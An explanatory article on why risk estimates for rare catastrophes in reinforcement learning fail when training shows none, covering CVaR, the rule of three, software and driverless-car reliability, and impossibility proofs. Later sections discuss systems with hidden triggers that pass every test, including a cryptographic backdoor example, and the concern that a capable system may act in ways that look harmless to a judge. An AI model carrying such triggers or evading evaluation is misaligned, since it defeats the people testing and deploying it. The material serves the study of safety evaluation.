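# Why catastrophes absent from training defeat purely empirical tail estimates

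## Tail estimates in safe reinforcement learning and the ways a catastrophe can be missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that episodes earn more reward.

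Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but some errors are too harmful to allow even once. An outcome is a catastrophe if a single occurrence outweighs the ordinary benefits of running the system. A robot can drop boxes while it learns to stack shelves, but it must not crush a person, and it may well finish training without having done so. The people who decide whether to deploy it want to know how likely it is to crush someone. They usually use a tail estimate, a number computed for the rare, severe end of the distribution of outcomes, and they have to compute it from episodes in which the event never occurred.

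### The constrained problem

Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that adds limits on harm to the pursuit of reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe its standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

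$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, $C(\tau)$ its total cost and $d$ the budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce. Many algorithms enforce the budget with a penalty weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. They train the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds $d$ and lowering it when the average falls below $d$.

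A policy's average cost can stay within budget while individual episodes go far over it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint, although one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. The penalty weight doesn't correct this because it responds only to the mean. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the term "expectation myopia" for this problem, in which many safe runs offset a few disastrous ones.

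Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect in five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are weak evidence that a policy can have an acceptable mean and a much worse tail. An algorithm called CPO gave clearer evidence on the easiest task, where its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

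### Two limits on the tail

One alternative is to cap how often the cost gets large. Choose a threshold $b$ and a small number $\delta$, and require

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big(C(\tau) > b\big) \le \delta .$$

The left-hand side is the violation probability. Given $n$ independent episodes with costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$, the natural estimate is the share of them above the threshold:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[C_i > b] .$$

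Engineers call this a chance constraint. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a limit on a quantile. If the 99th percentile of episode cost is within budget, then at least 99% of episodes are within budget.

The probability of a violation is an expected cost if a failed episode has a cost of 1 and every other episode has a cost of 0. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem this way. An expected cost can therefore measure the risk of disaster, but it obscures that risk when it combines mild and severe harms in one total.

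What a violation probability leaves out is the size of the violation. The other common limit, on conditional value at risk or CVaR, brings size back in. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. The constraint is that this average stay below some limit. To estimate it, sort the observed costs from smallest, $C_{(1)}$, to largest, $C_{(n)}$, and average the top $\alpha n$ of them (taking $\alpha n$ to be a whole number):

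$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=n-\alpha n+1}^{n} C_{(i)} .$$

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) developed learning algorithms for both kinds of limit in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They write $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so their $\alpha = 0.999$ corresponds to 0.001 in the notation above.

If the cost of the ten bad episodes under Tetteh and Fleming's policy rises from 100 to 1,000,000, the share of episodes over budget stays at 10%, but the CVaR over the worst tenth also rises from 100 to 1,000,000.

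### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to move pallets around a warehouse. Training lasts 100,000 episodes and no catastrophe occurs. Ordinary costs, such as scuffed boxes and late deliveries, lie between 0 and 10 per episode. A catastrophe, such as pulling a loaded rack down onto a worker, costs 1,000,000. The company computes CVaR as the mean cost of the worst 0.1% of episodes and plans 10 million episodes of deployment.

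The violation probability estimated from the training record is zero for any threshold between 10 and 1,000,000. The estimated CVaR is the average cost of the 100 highest-cost episodes and cannot exceed 10.

Now suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is one in a million per episode, in training and deployment alike. About nine training runs in ten would then finish without one, while deployment would bring ten on average. The catastrophe adds $10^{-6} \times 10^{6} = 1$ to the expected cost of an episode. That is small beside the spread of ordinary costs, and a budget a little above the ordinary average would let it through. Its contribution to the true CVaR is

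$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 10^{6}}{10^{-3}} = 1{,}000 ,$$

and ordinary costs add at most 10 more. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of at least 100.

The estimate would still have been wrong if a catastrophe had occurred during training. A single cost of 1,000,000 among the hundred worst episodes raises their average to at least 10,000, roughly ten times the true value. With 100,000 episodes, the estimate is therefore either far too low or far too high.

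General error bounds give the same warning. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) contains one for a sample estimate of CVaR when costs lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\eta)}{\alpha^{2} n}} .$$

With the robot's costs rescaled so that 1,000,000 becomes 1, and $\eta$ set to 0.05, the expression comes to about 12, but the maximum cost on this scale is 1. The bound also requires a known maximum cost, which the company has only because the example stipulates one.

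### Why the record can be clean

The example so far assumes that deployment resembles training and that the company would notice a catastrophe. Either assumption can fail, and two definitions help explain how.

The support of a distribution is the set of situations or outcomes it gives positive probability. For continuous quantities, where any exact value has probability zero, it is the set of values whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. A failure mode is one distinct way a system can fail, with its own causes and probability. The robot might bring down a rack because it misjudges a load, or run into somebody because low sun blinds its camera. These two failure modes can be missing from the data for different reasons.

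The simplest reason a catastrophe can be missing from the data is that it was possible but, by chance, did not happen. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, counting any fall as a catastrophic failure. After 300,000 episodes of training, it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 100,000 random episodes would contain no falls about four times in ten. Across five separately trained agents, the average wait for a failure ranged from 60,000 to 180,000 episodes.

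If a catastrophe is in the distribution but has not been drawn, testers can look for it by drawing more episodes or by choosing them better. Drawing more episodes lowers the upper bound on its probability, which is roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence after $n$ episodes without a catastrophe. Uesato and colleagues instead concentrated their tests on starting positions that looked difficult. Outside a simulator, though, drawing the catastrophe means causing it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent which learns about danger only from a failure signal must fail a few times during training, which is too many when the failures involve a real rack and a real worker.

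Running more training episodes cannot reveal a catastrophe that the training conditions exclude. Suppose the company trains its robot at night, when the aisles are empty, and deploys it on the day shift. Collisions with people then lie outside the support of the training distribution, and 10 million further night episodes would not contain one. If a person wanders into the aisle in one night episode out of a trillion, the collision is formally inside the support, but the company will almost certainly never see it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a similar case, in which a cleaning robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. The paper classes this as an accident in which the designer's objective was correct but the training data were inadequate. To estimate the risk, the company needs data from the deployment conditions or,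 failing that, an explicit assumption about how far those conditions can depart from training.

A catastrophe can also occur in the episodes but be missing from the cost signal. In another of Amodei and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. If nobody attached a cost to the vase, the episode is logged as a success. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, distinguishes this fault from an inaccurate model. A planner can predict perfectly that the vase will break even if its objective doesn't count this as harm.

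Sometimes the signal records the event but gets its size wrong. Chemingui and colleagues deliberately clip costs at the budget because they consider the exact size of an overrun secondary. With a budget of 25, a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000,000 therefore get the same score. The error can also be unintentional when people's preferences are used in place of a written cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives an example in which the true cost is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values account for much of the average. A standard preference model fits a symmetric distribution to this cost, underestimates its mean, and so classifies a violated constraint as satisfied.

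Human supervision can also keep catastrophes out of the data. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider robots whose operators step in whenever a collision is close. The recorded episode ends in a state that is still safe, though without the intervention, momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle. An algorithm that treats all such data as safe learns that moving toward the obstacle in this way is safe.

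A cost model that misses an event can make the penalty weight $\lambda$ ineffective. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1. The agent learns from a model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Real episodes reveal the violation, and $\lambda$ rises without limit. But the predicted penalty is $\lambda$ times zero for either action, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe one for its higher reward.

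When the signal doesn't register a catastrophe, it has to be repaired with knowledge from outside the data. Xue and colleagues give a large language model a written description of the safety constraint and have it write a deliberately over-cautious cost function. They then learn a model of the robot's movements from the safe data, use it to predict how episodes might have continued, and train on the predicted violations. This reduced violations considerably on simulated tasks, but only for the dangers that somebody had included in the description.

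In each case the warehouse company has the same record of 100,000 episodes with no cost above 10. It cannot tell from the costs alone whether it needs more tests, daytime data or a better definition of harm. To choose, it has to know how the episodes were generated and what the cost function counts.

### Christiano's "learning with catastrophes"

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated an aim stricter than any limit on a mean or a tail. He called the problem "learning with catastrophes" and defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. In 2018, he explained that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails may quickly do irreversible damage. Even if such a system fails in new conditions or with small probability, it should never fail too badly.

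In the 2016 formulation, each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, together with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can consult an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. Once the agent is acting in the world, they can no longer consult it, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed. The formulation measures success by the probability of that failure and the total reward if it does not happen. In the version closest to the warehouse example, a long training phase comes before deployment, and only catastrophes after training count.

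Because the oracle can judge transcripts that no real episode produced, the developers do not have to rely on sampling to find catastrophes. In principle they could search every possible environment for one in which the agent behaves catastrophically, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds no more. This would cover events that could have occurred in training but did not, as well as events that training conditions exclude. It would still miss any harm that the oracle fails to recognise, and Christiano expected that a capable system might take actions that look inoffensive to a human judge.

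The formulation also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This would be false if the oracle's labels depended only on outcomes, since a sufficiently hostile environment can produce a terrible outcome against any policy. Christiano therefore counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. The remaining obstacle is the search, whose size grows exponentially. Christiano left the design of a practical algorithm as an open problem.

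## What a failure-free record proves when conditions stay the same

A failure-free record is most informative when the episodes are independent, the conditions never change and the same policy runs throughout. The warehouse company's record doesn't fully meet these conditions, because training keeps altering the policy and its 100,000 episodes therefore test many slightly different policies. In the company's favor, this section assumes that the final policy ran in all of them, under the same conditions it will meet in deployment.

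### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe in one episode. The probability that $n$ independent episodes all pass without one is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record becomes a one-in-twenty event:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

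$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If $p$ were larger than $3/n$, fewer than one in twenty records of this length would be free of failures, which is all "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that chance would depend on what one believed about $p$ beforehand.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) therefore gives 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim a failure probability of one in a million at that confidence level. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a table based on the same arithmetic, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The table requires 300,000 failure-free demands to support a failure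 probability of $10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence.

A clean record is proof only if the tests cover every possible input. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could test every input within a day for a program that reads three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags. A robot with a camera has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

### What the bound allows in the warehouse

With 100,000 clean episodes, $p$ may be as high as $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which would mean an average of 300 catastrophes over 10 million episodes of deployment. There could also be none, since a clean record puts no lower limit on $p$. To reduce the upper bound to one expected catastrophe, the company would need 30 million clean episodes, three times as many as it plans to run in deployment.

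The same bound gives a correction to the CVaR. As in the earlier calculation, catastrophes of cost $C$ add $pC/\alpha$ (provided $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$) and ordinary costs add at most 10, so at 95% confidence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} \le 10 + \frac{3C}{\alpha n} .$$

With $C = 10^6$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 10^5$, the second term, the correction, is 30,000, while the sample estimate was below 10. Reducing the correction to 10 would take 300 million failure-free episodes.

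The correction grows in proportion to $C$, and the clean record contains no information about $C$. If the robot could also start a fire that cost a hundred times as much as a falling rack, the correction would be 3 million on the same data. If nobody can name a largest possible cost, the formula gives no finite bound on the CVaR or the expected harm, however long the record is, although the record still provides an upper bound on how often catastrophes happen.

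### How long the tests would have to be

Engineers have already met this problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would run, on average, before it produced one failure. They took a required failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission and assumed a constant failure rate, which gives a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing a single copy would therefore take more than a million years. Ten copies running in parallel would take $10^9$ hours each, or about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also very weak evidence, so a test with tolerable error rates would take even longer.

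The requirement is so strict because the fleet is large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a rate of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each system adds its own risk.

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could be tested to this standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. Extrapolating from a series of repaired bugs also left the required testing time impractically long.

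Having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs can greatly lower the estimated failure rate, but the estimate assumes that the versions fail independently. That assumption needs its own evidence, and a clean record is poor evidence for it. If each version fails once in $10^5$ hours, independence implies that two will fail together only about once in $10^{10}$ hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that joint failures occur once in $10^7$ hours, a thousand times more often. A test lasting 100 years would probably still produce none. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. They could detect the problem only because the programs failed fairly often.

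Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the data. For an observer who starts out ignorant of the rate, in a particular mathematical sense, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

A system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another $t_0$. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours. Measured in episodes, the warehouse company's chance of a deployment without catastrophe is 100,000 in 10.1 million, or about 1%.

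That 1% depends heavily on the starting belief. Someone with sound reasons to think catastrophes very rare would give a much higher number, but that number would come mostly from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. Conservative Bayesian methods are meant to require less prior belief.

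Testing can still verify more modest targets. The software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed up to one failure per 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. The rule of three requires about 3,000 failure-free demands to show this. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. Airliner computers have done much better than that, but this was shown only after they entered service. A contributor to a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, inferred a rate of around $10^{-8}$ failures per hour from hundreds of millions of hours in service with passengers on board.

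### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

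Smaller distances provide little evidence about death rates. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) made this point about 96 million miles of data from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about one death over that distance and would have none about a third of the time.

Waymo's fleet has since almost reached Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, with 271.3 million miles reported without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's headline safety results combine deaths and serious injuries in one category, with about three such crashes against roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. If none of the three was fatal, the fleet is only now reaching the point where a clean record would show a death rate no worse than the 2016 benchmark. A single death would raise the upper bound to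 about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above it. The comparison is rough, and Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

The evidence is much stronger for serious and fatal crashes combined, and Waymo's city figures show how much its strength depends on the distance driven. Three cities had no such crash in the published data. The table compares the rule-of-three bound for each of these cities with the human rate Waymo uses as its benchmark.

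| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper bound, crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that the cars do better than people. In Austin, it is barely enough to show this. In Atlanta, the upper bound on the cars' failure rate is above the human rate, so the clean record there doesn't yet show an improvement.

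More frequent crashes are easier to study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. Deaths may fall in the same proportion, but concluding this from these figures requires an assumption about how minor and fatal crashes are related. A driverless car could avoid nearly all the ordinary collisions that people have and still have some rare, fatal failure of its own.

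A failure-free record also depends on which deaths count as failures. In August 2026 CBS News reported that a man in Dallas had died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so such a death could end a failure-free record without revealing a flaw in the driving software.

### Whether software failures are random at all

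The calculations treat the fleet's entire mileage as repeated trials of one system. Daniels and Tudor object that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the earlier evidence is still valid. Their more basic objection is that a program doesn't fail at random, because it does the same thing every time it has the same inputs and internal state.

One example is a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the rule of three would put the failure probability below one in 21,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without a fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

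Butler and Finelli had already answered the general point. They wrote that a program is either correct or incorrect, but it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so its failures are unpredictable too. In the mailing-list discussion, Littlewood (2015) agreed with Tudor that the randomness is in the environment. Ladkin (2022) argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the examples break the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because a proper test would have sampled from all the dates on which the program would run.

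The reply is mathematically correct, but the objectors are partly right, because a clean record cannot show whether its own conditions hold. The leap-day program's log looks the same whether or not the tester thought about dates, so someone has to know from another source that the program reads the calendar.

For a reactor protection system, engineers can make that case from how the plant works. Littlewood and Strigini note that demands on it may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next, and that there are good arguments that the failure probability stays roughly constant for some time. The warehouse company would find the case harder to make. If the robot runs a thousand episodes in one night with the same racks and lighting and nearly the same loads, those episodes are closer to one trial repeated than to a thousand independent trials. The $n$ in $3/n$ is then smaller than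 100,000, and the company can't tell by how much from the costs alone.

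## Why no estimator can separate a safe system from an unsafe one on identical data

Even if the company's 100,000 episodes are independent, they all come from night shifts, and the robot will work day shifts. A short proof shows that no statistic, including ones more sophisticated than the rule of three, can reliably estimate the day-shift risk from the night log.

### Two robots and one log

Suppose two warehouse robots behave identically except when a person steps into the aisle. The safe robot stops, and the unsafe one swerves and pulls down a rack. The situations where they differ form the trigger set. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a test episode contains a trigger, and $\delta$ the probability that a deployment episode does. Since people work in the warehouse by day, take $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 1\%$.

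Let $r$ be the safe robot's average cost per deployment episode. Let $L$, the loss gap, be the extra cost that the unsafe robot causes on average when it meets a trigger. The expected costs in deployment are then

$$R_{\text{safe}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{unsafe}} = r + \delta L .$$

With $L = 1{,}000{,}000$, the unsafe robot's average loss per episode is 10,000 higher. Over 10 million episodes, it would cause about 100,000 catastrophes if nobody stopped it.

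Now put both robots through the same $m$ test episodes. If none contains a trigger, the two logs match line for line, and the probability of this is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Only the other runs can make any pattern in the log more likely for one robot than for the other. Statisticians call the largest such difference in probability, over all possible patterns, the total variation distance. Here it satisfies

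$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{safe}}, P_{\text{unsafe}}) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

For 100,000 episodes the right-hand side is about 0.095, so an alarm rule that goes off for the safe robot in 5% of test runs can go off for the unsafe robot in at most 14.5%.

The same reasoning limits any rule that turns a log into an estimate of deployment cost. When no test episode contains a trigger, the rule returns the same number $x$ for both robots. The two true values are $\delta L$ apart, so $x$ cannot be close to both:

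$$|x - r| + |x - (r + \delta L)| \ge \delta L .$$

Averaged over all runs, the rule's errors for the two robots therefore add up to at least $\delta L(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The larger of the two must be at least half of that:

$$\text{worst expected error} \ \ge\ \frac{\delta L}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a slightly weaker bound, $(\delta L/4)(1-\varepsilon)^m$, because its proof first reduces the estimate to a guess about which system is present, which loses a factor of two. Both arguments are cases of Le Cam's two-point method. The main condition in the method's general form, as presented in *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021), is that no single answer has a small total error across the two worlds.

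With the warehouse numbers, Srivastava's bound is $0.0023L$ and the sharper one is $0.0045L$, or about 2,300 and 4,500 per episode. Ignoring the log and guessing halfway between the two robots' values would give an error of $0.005L$ in either case, so 100,000 clean episodes can reduce that error by at most a tenth.

The same argument applies to CVaR. A catastrophe occurs in 1% of the unsafe robot's day episodes, so its worst 0.1% are all catastrophes. Its CVaR is therefore 1,000,000, while the safe robot's is at most 10. Any estimate of CVaR from the night log must be wrong by more than 450,000 on average for one of the robots.

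More night episodes help only if some of them contain triggers. The table gives the sharper bound for two values of $\varepsilon$.

| Night episodes | Bound if $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Bound if $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.0050L$ | $0.0050L$ |
| 100,000 | $0.0045L$ | $0.0050L$ |
| 1 million | $0.0018L$ | $0.0050L$ |
| 3 million | $0.00025L$ | $0.0050L$ |

At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, three million episodes give a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger, by the rule of three. If nobody ever enters the aisle at night, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the two robots produce the same distribution of logs and the bound stays at $\delta L/2$ for every sample size. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that tests can narrow the possibilities to a set of systems that behave alike under test but cannot determine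 which of them is being tested.

Theorists who study how learned rules transfer between distributions have reached similar results. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which a learner's error on the new distribution can exceed one half with high probability, even though the correct answer for each input stays the same and the two input distributions are close in a technical sense.

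Testing is still useful despite the proof, because a trigger that is common in the tests will soon show up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief about an AI model that might produce harmful output. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate rise by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate rise by a factor of only 1.3. At rates a hundred times lower still, the odds hardly change.

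### Choosing the tests

A tester who suspects that the robot is dangerous around people can put a mannequin in the aisle instead of waiting for triggers to turn up, and that one test might separate the two robots. Kaur's calculations show how informative a well-aimed test can be. Suppose a procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If it provokes none, that single attempt is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where an unsafe model fails once in a thousand prompts and a safe one fails half as often.

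To aim like this, the tester needs some idea of where the danger lies. Srivastava's second theorem covers the worst case, in which the tester has none. The construction puts each possible input into the trigger set with probability $\varepsilon$, using a hash function, a formula that scatters inputs as if by lottery. Results on the inputs tried so far give no clue about the next one, so any new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger. After $m$ tests the chance of having found one is at most $m\varepsilon$. Until then the safe and unsafe systems give identical answers, and the two-world argument applies again. The bound is

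$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon) .$$

The leading factor is now $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because the lottery picks triggers without regard to where the system will work, so on average a fraction $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs are triggers too. With the warehouse numbers, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-7}L$, roughly 10,000 times smaller than Srivastava's first bound. An unsafe robot of this kind would still cause about ten catastrophes over the planned deployment, and 100,000 tests would reveal the fault at most one time in ten, however the tester chose them.

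The proof also requires the tested inputs to be a negligible share of those the system will receive in deployment, which Srivastava does not state. The condition matters because a tester who could try every input would find every trigger.

A large gap between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta can remain even when the tester actively searches for failures, if deployment involves a secret that the tester lacks. In Srivastava's cryptographic example, every deployment input carries a valid code, and the unsafe system misbehaves whenever it receives one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid codes for given inputs, so a tester with neither the key nor access to the function behind the codes has practically no chance of triggering the misbehavior. The example relies on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, and it is closer to sabotage than to an ordinary warehouse accident.

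Srivastava proposes a remedy: a probe that looks inside the network to detect whether the trigger condition is active. The guarantee holds only if the probe is better than chance and its error rates are known, and the number of samples needed grows quickly as the probe gets worse. The method also requires samples from deployment, so the company would need data from the day shift as well as the night log.

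### Costs without a ceiling

The two-world proof works even when losses are bounded, because the difficulty comes from the change in conditions. The correction to the CVaR had a different problem. Even if conditions stay the same, a record without catastrophes puts no limit on the average loss unless the largest possible loss is known.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Suppose a method computes an upper bound on a mean from a sample, and the bound is always finite for at least one distribution. Then there are other distributions with finite means for which the bound is almost always too low. This holds even if we collect data one observation at a time and decide when to stop, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

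A compact construction in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows why. Choose a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and let the cost $Y$ of an episode be

$$Y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } a^{1/n}, \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All $n$ observed costs are then zero with probability $a$, whatever $u$ is. The mean cost is $(1 - a^{1/n})u$, which grows without limit as $u$ grows.

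Take $a = 0.9$ and $n = 100{,}000$, so that the large cost occurs about once in a million episodes. Suppose a method reports that the mean cost is at most 50 whenever it receives 100,000 zeros. If $u$ is 100 million, the true mean is about 105, and the method is wrong at least nine times in ten. Its designer could raise the reported bound to 5,000, but that would still be too low if $u$ were 10 billion. Moving $a$ closer to 1 makes the large cost rarer and the method more likely to fail, provided $u$ rises to compensate. Adding a tiny chance of an enormous cost to any ordinary distribution, not just one that always gives zero, has the same effect.

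Standard methods such as the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, can't separate the two systems either. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that resampling a sample of zeros produces only zeros, so the resulting interval misses a nonzero true mean. For any one distribution with finite variance, the usual intervals become accurate as the sample grows, but the sample size required depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know.

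Knowing the largest possible loss solves the problem, and Romano and Wolf construct valid intervals on that assumption. Assuming only that the variance is finite is not enough. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, study distributions in which rare, large observations account for most of the variance. They define an effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the number of observations because ordinary observations reveal little about the spread. Given a lower limit on the effective sample size, they build intervals of the best possible length. They also prove that an analyst cannot in general learn the right limit from the data and shorten the interval accordingly, so the limit has to be supplied beforehand.

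### Whether real systems resemble the worst case

An engineer could accept the proofs but object that they rely on systems built to defeat the tester. Faults in real robots aren't assigned at random. A robot that is dangerous around people may also brake late near pallets, and its log would then contain near misses. Srivastava concedes that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

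The objection may well be right about most robots, but the clean log can't show that it is right about this one, because the log would probably look the same either way. The engineer needs other grounds for confidence, such as knowledge of how the robot works or experience with similar machines.

Suppose we believe from experience that only one robot in 1,000 has a fault like the one in the two-world example. After 100,000 clean night episodes, the probability that this robot has it falls to about one in 1,100. As in Littlewood and Strigini's example, nearly all our confidence that the robot is safe comes from the starting belief. The expected number of catastrophes over 10 million day episodes is still about 90, because a faulty robot would cause so many.

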